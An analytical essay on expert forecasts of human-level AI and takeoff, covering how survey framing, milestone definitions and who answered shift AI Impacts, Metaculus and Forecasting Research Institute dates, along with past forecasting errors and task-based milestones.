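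The gap between the two milestones has shrunk in years, but full automation is still forecast to take about four times as long as HLMI. In the latest edition, HLMI was about 18 years away and full automation about 74. The ratio was also close to four in 2022 and 2023, and a little under three in 2016.

*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that different people answered the two questions, so no respondent contradicted themselves. Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asks whether researchers expect AI to surpass people at everything and then sit unused for generations. That would follow only if the same people held both views. More likely, the answers differ because many respondents have no settled date in mind and work one out from whatever the question makes them think of.

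Before answering the full-automation question, respondents considered particular occupations, such as truck driver and surgeon, and named one they thought would be among the last to be automated, so they had hard cases in mind. The HLMI question has no such preparation, so respondents may have answered it from a general impression of how fast AI is moving. AI Impacts says it doesn't know why the gap between the two forecasts is so large.

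Forecasts also depend on whether the question asks for a year or a probability. AI Impacts asks some people for the year by which a milestone will have a given probability, and others for its probability by a given year. In 2016, people asked for a year gave a median of 40 years for a 50 per cent chance of HLMI, but people asked for the probability within 40 years gave a median of only 30 per cent. Changing the milestone changed the probabilities even more. The median probability within 20 years was 10 per cent for HLMI and 0.01 per cent for full automation. To get its published dates, AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's answers, averages the curves and finds the year when the average reaches 50 per cent.

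Sarma and colleagues estimate that framing can move dates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. The HLMI median moved by 19 years between 2016 and December 2024, so framing can matter almost as much as eight years of news about AI. AI Impacts kept nearly all the wording the same between editions, which makes the trend more reliable than any single date, but it widened its sample. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 people from six conferences and journals in 2023, compared with 738 from two conferences the year before. Part of the 12-year drop between those surveys could therefore reflect who answered.

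Readers can also mistake what a question asked. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts and *superforecasters*, who have outstanding records in forecasting contests. *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the panel, gave the average expert's chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 as 23 per cent. A reader objected that this misreported the answers. The question had asked what share of the panel would choose each description of progress in 2030. Someone could be sure that 23 per cent of the panel will choose "rapid", and that most will choose something else, without thinking that rapid progress has a 23 per cent chance.

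### What respondents expect after the human level

AI Impacts also asks researchers to suppose that HLMI exists and estimate how likely AI is to become vastly better than humans at all professions soon afterwards. In 2016, the median answers were 10 per cent within two years and 50 per cent within thirty. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the thirty-year figure was 60 per cent. The median respondent that year also gave an 80 per cent chance that machine intelligence would dramatically speed up global technological progress, for example by a factor of ten, within thirty years of HLMI.

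Another question sets out the argument for an intelligence explosion that makes technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. In 2022 the median respondent gave this argument an "about even chance" of being broadly right. Yet a typical respondent puts only a one-in-ten chance on AI becoming vastly superhuman within two years of HLMI.

Müller and Bostrom (2025), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, report an older survey of experts, from 2012 and 2013, that started from a much lower level. It defined high-level machine intelligence as a system that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of reaching that level, and a 75 per cent chance within thirty.

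The estimated chance of a two-year takeoff was 10 per cent in both surveys. It ought to be lower in Müller and Bostrom's, which starts from the level of a typical worker, because AI has further to go from there than from a level above every worker. The comparison is rough, because the two surveys had different respondents and Müller and Bostrom set an easier end point for the takeoff (most professions instead of all). Still, the matching figures suggest that respondents react to the general idea of a human level more than to its exact definition.

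### When the clock starts

Suppose an AI reaches the level of a typical person on one new skill each year from 2021 to 2030, and takes five more years on each skill to go far beyond the best human. If AGI means typical human ability at six of the ten skills, it arrives in 2026. If it means all ten, it arrives in 2030, when the AI is already far beyond the best human at half of them. Superintelligence in all ten skills comes in 2035. For the same AI, takeoff therefore lasts nine years by the lenient definition and five by the demanding one.

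This example fits Cotra's observation that the shortest forecasts tend to concern a mild AGI, and the opposite also holds. One defender of gradual takeoff expects only months to pass between AI that is better than people at everything and an explosion in technology. Someone who measures takeoff from the point when AI can do ordinary office work could agree with every date in that forecast and still call the takeoff slow.

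Current forecasts use very different starting points. The AI Futures Project, a research group that models timelines and takeoff, uses a milestone called the *Automated Coder*, which an AI company reaches when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

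Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public, has two AGI questions. For "weakly general AI", a single system must:

- pass a fairly easy Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person
- work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to
- score in the top quarter on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam
- learn to explore the first level of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from limited practice

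The question about the "first general AI system" requires the system to pass a two-hour Turing test with images and sound, score highly on MMLU and on programming problems, and use a robot to assemble a complicated model car from its instructions.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a demanding definition of AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute surveyed its panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Only people who assumed that this would happen by then gave a date.

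| Milestone | Median forecast | When people made it |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (Kokotajlo) | Mid-2028 | April 2026 |
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | August 2028 | July 2026 |
| First general AI system (Metaculus) | October 2032 | July 2026 |
| HLMI (AI Impacts) | 2042 | December 2024 |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters, if before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
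| Full automation of labour (AI Impacts) | 2098 | December 2024 |

On Metaculus alone, the length of takeoff changes by more than four years depending on which definition of human-level AI marks its start. The definition with the later date does not necessarily describe a more powerful AI. A system could transform scientific research and still fail the harder definition because it could not assemble a model car with a robot hand.

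Definitions don't explain the whole spread. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI requires less than HLMI, because it leaves out physical work, and its panel answered 16 months after the HLMI survey, following a period of rapid progress. Yet the panel's experts gave a date eight years later. That date is conditional on AGI arriving by 2100. With a 20 per cent chance that it doesn't, the overall probability reaches one half only when the conditional probability reaches 62.5 per cent, which puts the true median later still, some time after 2050. The requirement that most of the panel agree may add a few years. The rest of the difference probably comes from who answered and what they believe about AI.

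Under a lenient enough definition, takeoff has already started. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes a poll of 103 researchers that the website Cybernews ran in October. The poll defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. By this definition, 22 per cent thought that AGI already existed, but only 6 per cent thought that superintelligence did. So at least 16 per cent of the respondents should believe that takeoff in Bostrom's sense has begun but not finished. The sample is small, and researchers with strong views may have been more likely to reply.

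Definitions of the end point vary just as much. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) notes that some advocates have in mind a machine 100 to 1,000 times as intelligent as a human, while the philosopher David Chalmers considers a machine that is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. If intelligence could be measured in multiples and doubled every two years, a hundredfold increase would take about 13 years and a thousandfold increase about 20.

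Some critics reject Bostrom's definition of takeoff altogether as anthropocentric, because it measures AI against people at points where nothing important need happen. An AI might begin to improve itself long before it matched people at everything. It might also surpass people at almost everything and still lack the power that would give its owner lasting control, the power to stop a rival AI from being deployed. The definition also leaves unclear whether takeoff ends when AI surpasses the people of 2014 or people using the latest AI tools.

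These critics suggest two other milestones: AI that matches an average engineer in at least one messy, real-world field of science, and AI strong enough to prevent anyone from deploying a competitor. The first also compares AI to humans, but much more narrowly. The critics are right that the general human level has no special strategic importance unless there is a threshold there. It is still useful for explaining to people who have never seen a benchmark what AI can do.

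### Whether forecasters anchor on the human level

*Anchoring* is the tendency to start from a number one has just seen and adjust too little, even if the number is irrelevant. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1974, participants watched a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. They then said whether African countries made up more or less than that percentage of United Nations members, and estimated the actual percentage. The median estimate was 25 among those who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65.

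People who picture a human-level AI as a clever colleague may adjust too little from that picture when they imagine its successors, and so expect a slow takeoff. Forecasters might also start from a well-known date, such as the one on Metaculus, and stay too close to it.

A direct test would be easy to run. Researchers could ask half of a sample whether HLMI will come before or after 2035, ask the other half the same question about 2100, and then ask everyone for a date. If the groups gave different dates, the irrelevant year in the first question would have to be the cause. The AI Impacts surveys instead vary the milestone and the form of the answer.

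The gap between HLMI and full automation is therefore evidence of framing, but calling it anchoring would be an overstatement. Thinking about surgeons gives respondents reasons to expect a later date, whereas a number on a wheel is irrelevant to the question. The choice between years and probabilities is a little more like the wheel experiment, because one version of the question gives respondents specific years. But the other version gives them specific percentages, so the difference in answers doesn't show which numbers, if any, affected them.

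Anchoring on the human level could also explain the matching 10 per cent chances of a two-year takeoff, but other explanations fit equally well, such as the habit of answering "10 per cent" for anything unlikely but possible. Moving towards a published forecast isn't necessarily a bias, since other people's forecasts, unlike the number on the wheel, contain information. Framing and definitions have measured effects on AI forecasts, but an anchoring effect is only a reasonable guess.

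### How forecasts of human-level performance turned out

Early forecasts were often far too optimistic. In 1957 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 he expected that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do.

Recent forecasts have more often underestimated AI progress, at least on tests. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters put the chance at 2.3 per cent and AI experts at 8.6 per cent. AI reached the gold standard in July 2025. In a later survey, the panel's median expert expected the best AI to score 14 per cent on the hard problems of a programming benchmark in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon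 after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

The largest forecasting error may be in mathematics. Researchers in the 2023 survey expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems worthy of a top journal, and 27 years to solve a famous open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the prize problems, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Spread evenly over the 15 years to 2040, that chance would be 4 per cent a year.

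In September 2026, less than a year after that paper, an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the prize problems, was announced (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026, *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*). If the solution is correct, AI did in three years what the 2023 respondents had expected to take 27.

Forecasts of ordinary work have a more mixed record. The 2016 respondents expected AI to write good high-school essays by 2026 and to drive trucks as well as people do by 2027. Language models could write such essays by about 2023, but driverless trucks still run on only a limited number of routes. Forecasters' errors on mathematics and programming tests are therefore a stronger reason to move forecasts of those skills earlier than to move the date of HLMI. HLMI also includes every kind of physical work and every job where success is hard to check.

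HLMI forecasts have hardly been tested. The 2016 survey gave a 10 per cent chance of HLMI by 2025, so its failure to arrive was the likely outcome under that forecast. The 2023 survey gave a 10 per cent chance by 2027. If HLMI doesn't arrive by then either, that will be little evidence for or against a median in the 2040s.

The AI Futures Project has kept its milestones roughly the same while moving its dates. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because it predicted that AI would speed up research less before that point. The forecasts of April 2026 moved earlier again, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved them slightly earlier still. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November update whose title says that the intelligence explosion will probably happen in 2027 "after all".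 Definitions alone can't explain shifts of several years within twelve months by the same people. The shifts show how much a date can depend on a few uncertain estimates.

### Milestones based on tasks, output and research

Naming a specific task can avoid arguments over the human level. The 2023 respondents thought AI had at least an even chance of being able to build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028. Anyone can check whether that has happened, but a single task is a scoring threshold, and completing it may be weak evidence that AI can do the next one. Sarma and colleagues suggest broader thresholds for governments. Once AI can complete software projects of several weeks without supervision, or substantially automates more than half of AI research, they suggest that governments rethink any plan that assumes slow progress.

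The Automated Coder milestone compares the value of a company's AI with that of its engineers, so a company can reach it before coding is fully automated, despite what the name suggests. Suppose the engineers and AI together produce software worth 100, the AI alone would produce 45 and the engineers alone 40. The company would rather lose the engineers than the AI, so it has reached the milestone, even though the AI alone would produce less than half as much as the two together. The milestone would come later if it required the engineers to add almost nothing.

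Economic output, like Christiano's test, measures what AI does outside the laboratory, but it responds late. The speed of AI research responds much sooner. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI will complete months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. Research speed can also be measured without judging general ability. In the Cybernews poll, 26 per cent thought that AI could already accelerate its own development, slightly more than thought AGI existed. The main drawback of using research speed is that the necessary records are held by companies that have reasons to keep them private.

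In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Cotra proposes a measure that outsiders could observe. She supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and spacecraft, and asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would make in each calendar year. People who expect a fast takeoff think the fields would soon make centuries of progress in months or less, while many sceptics expect research to speed up only modestly.

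Forecasters who agree on a date for AGI can still disagree on this measure. If technology advances 1.2 old-pace years per calendar year, a country that is six months ahead in AI gains a lead of about seven months in weapons and industry. At 100 old-pace years per calendar year, that lead is 50 years. In the fast scenario, Cotra notes, physical technology hardly changes while AI is improving itself. Factories and laboratories would therefore give little early warning, because they would look normal until most of the software takeoff was over.
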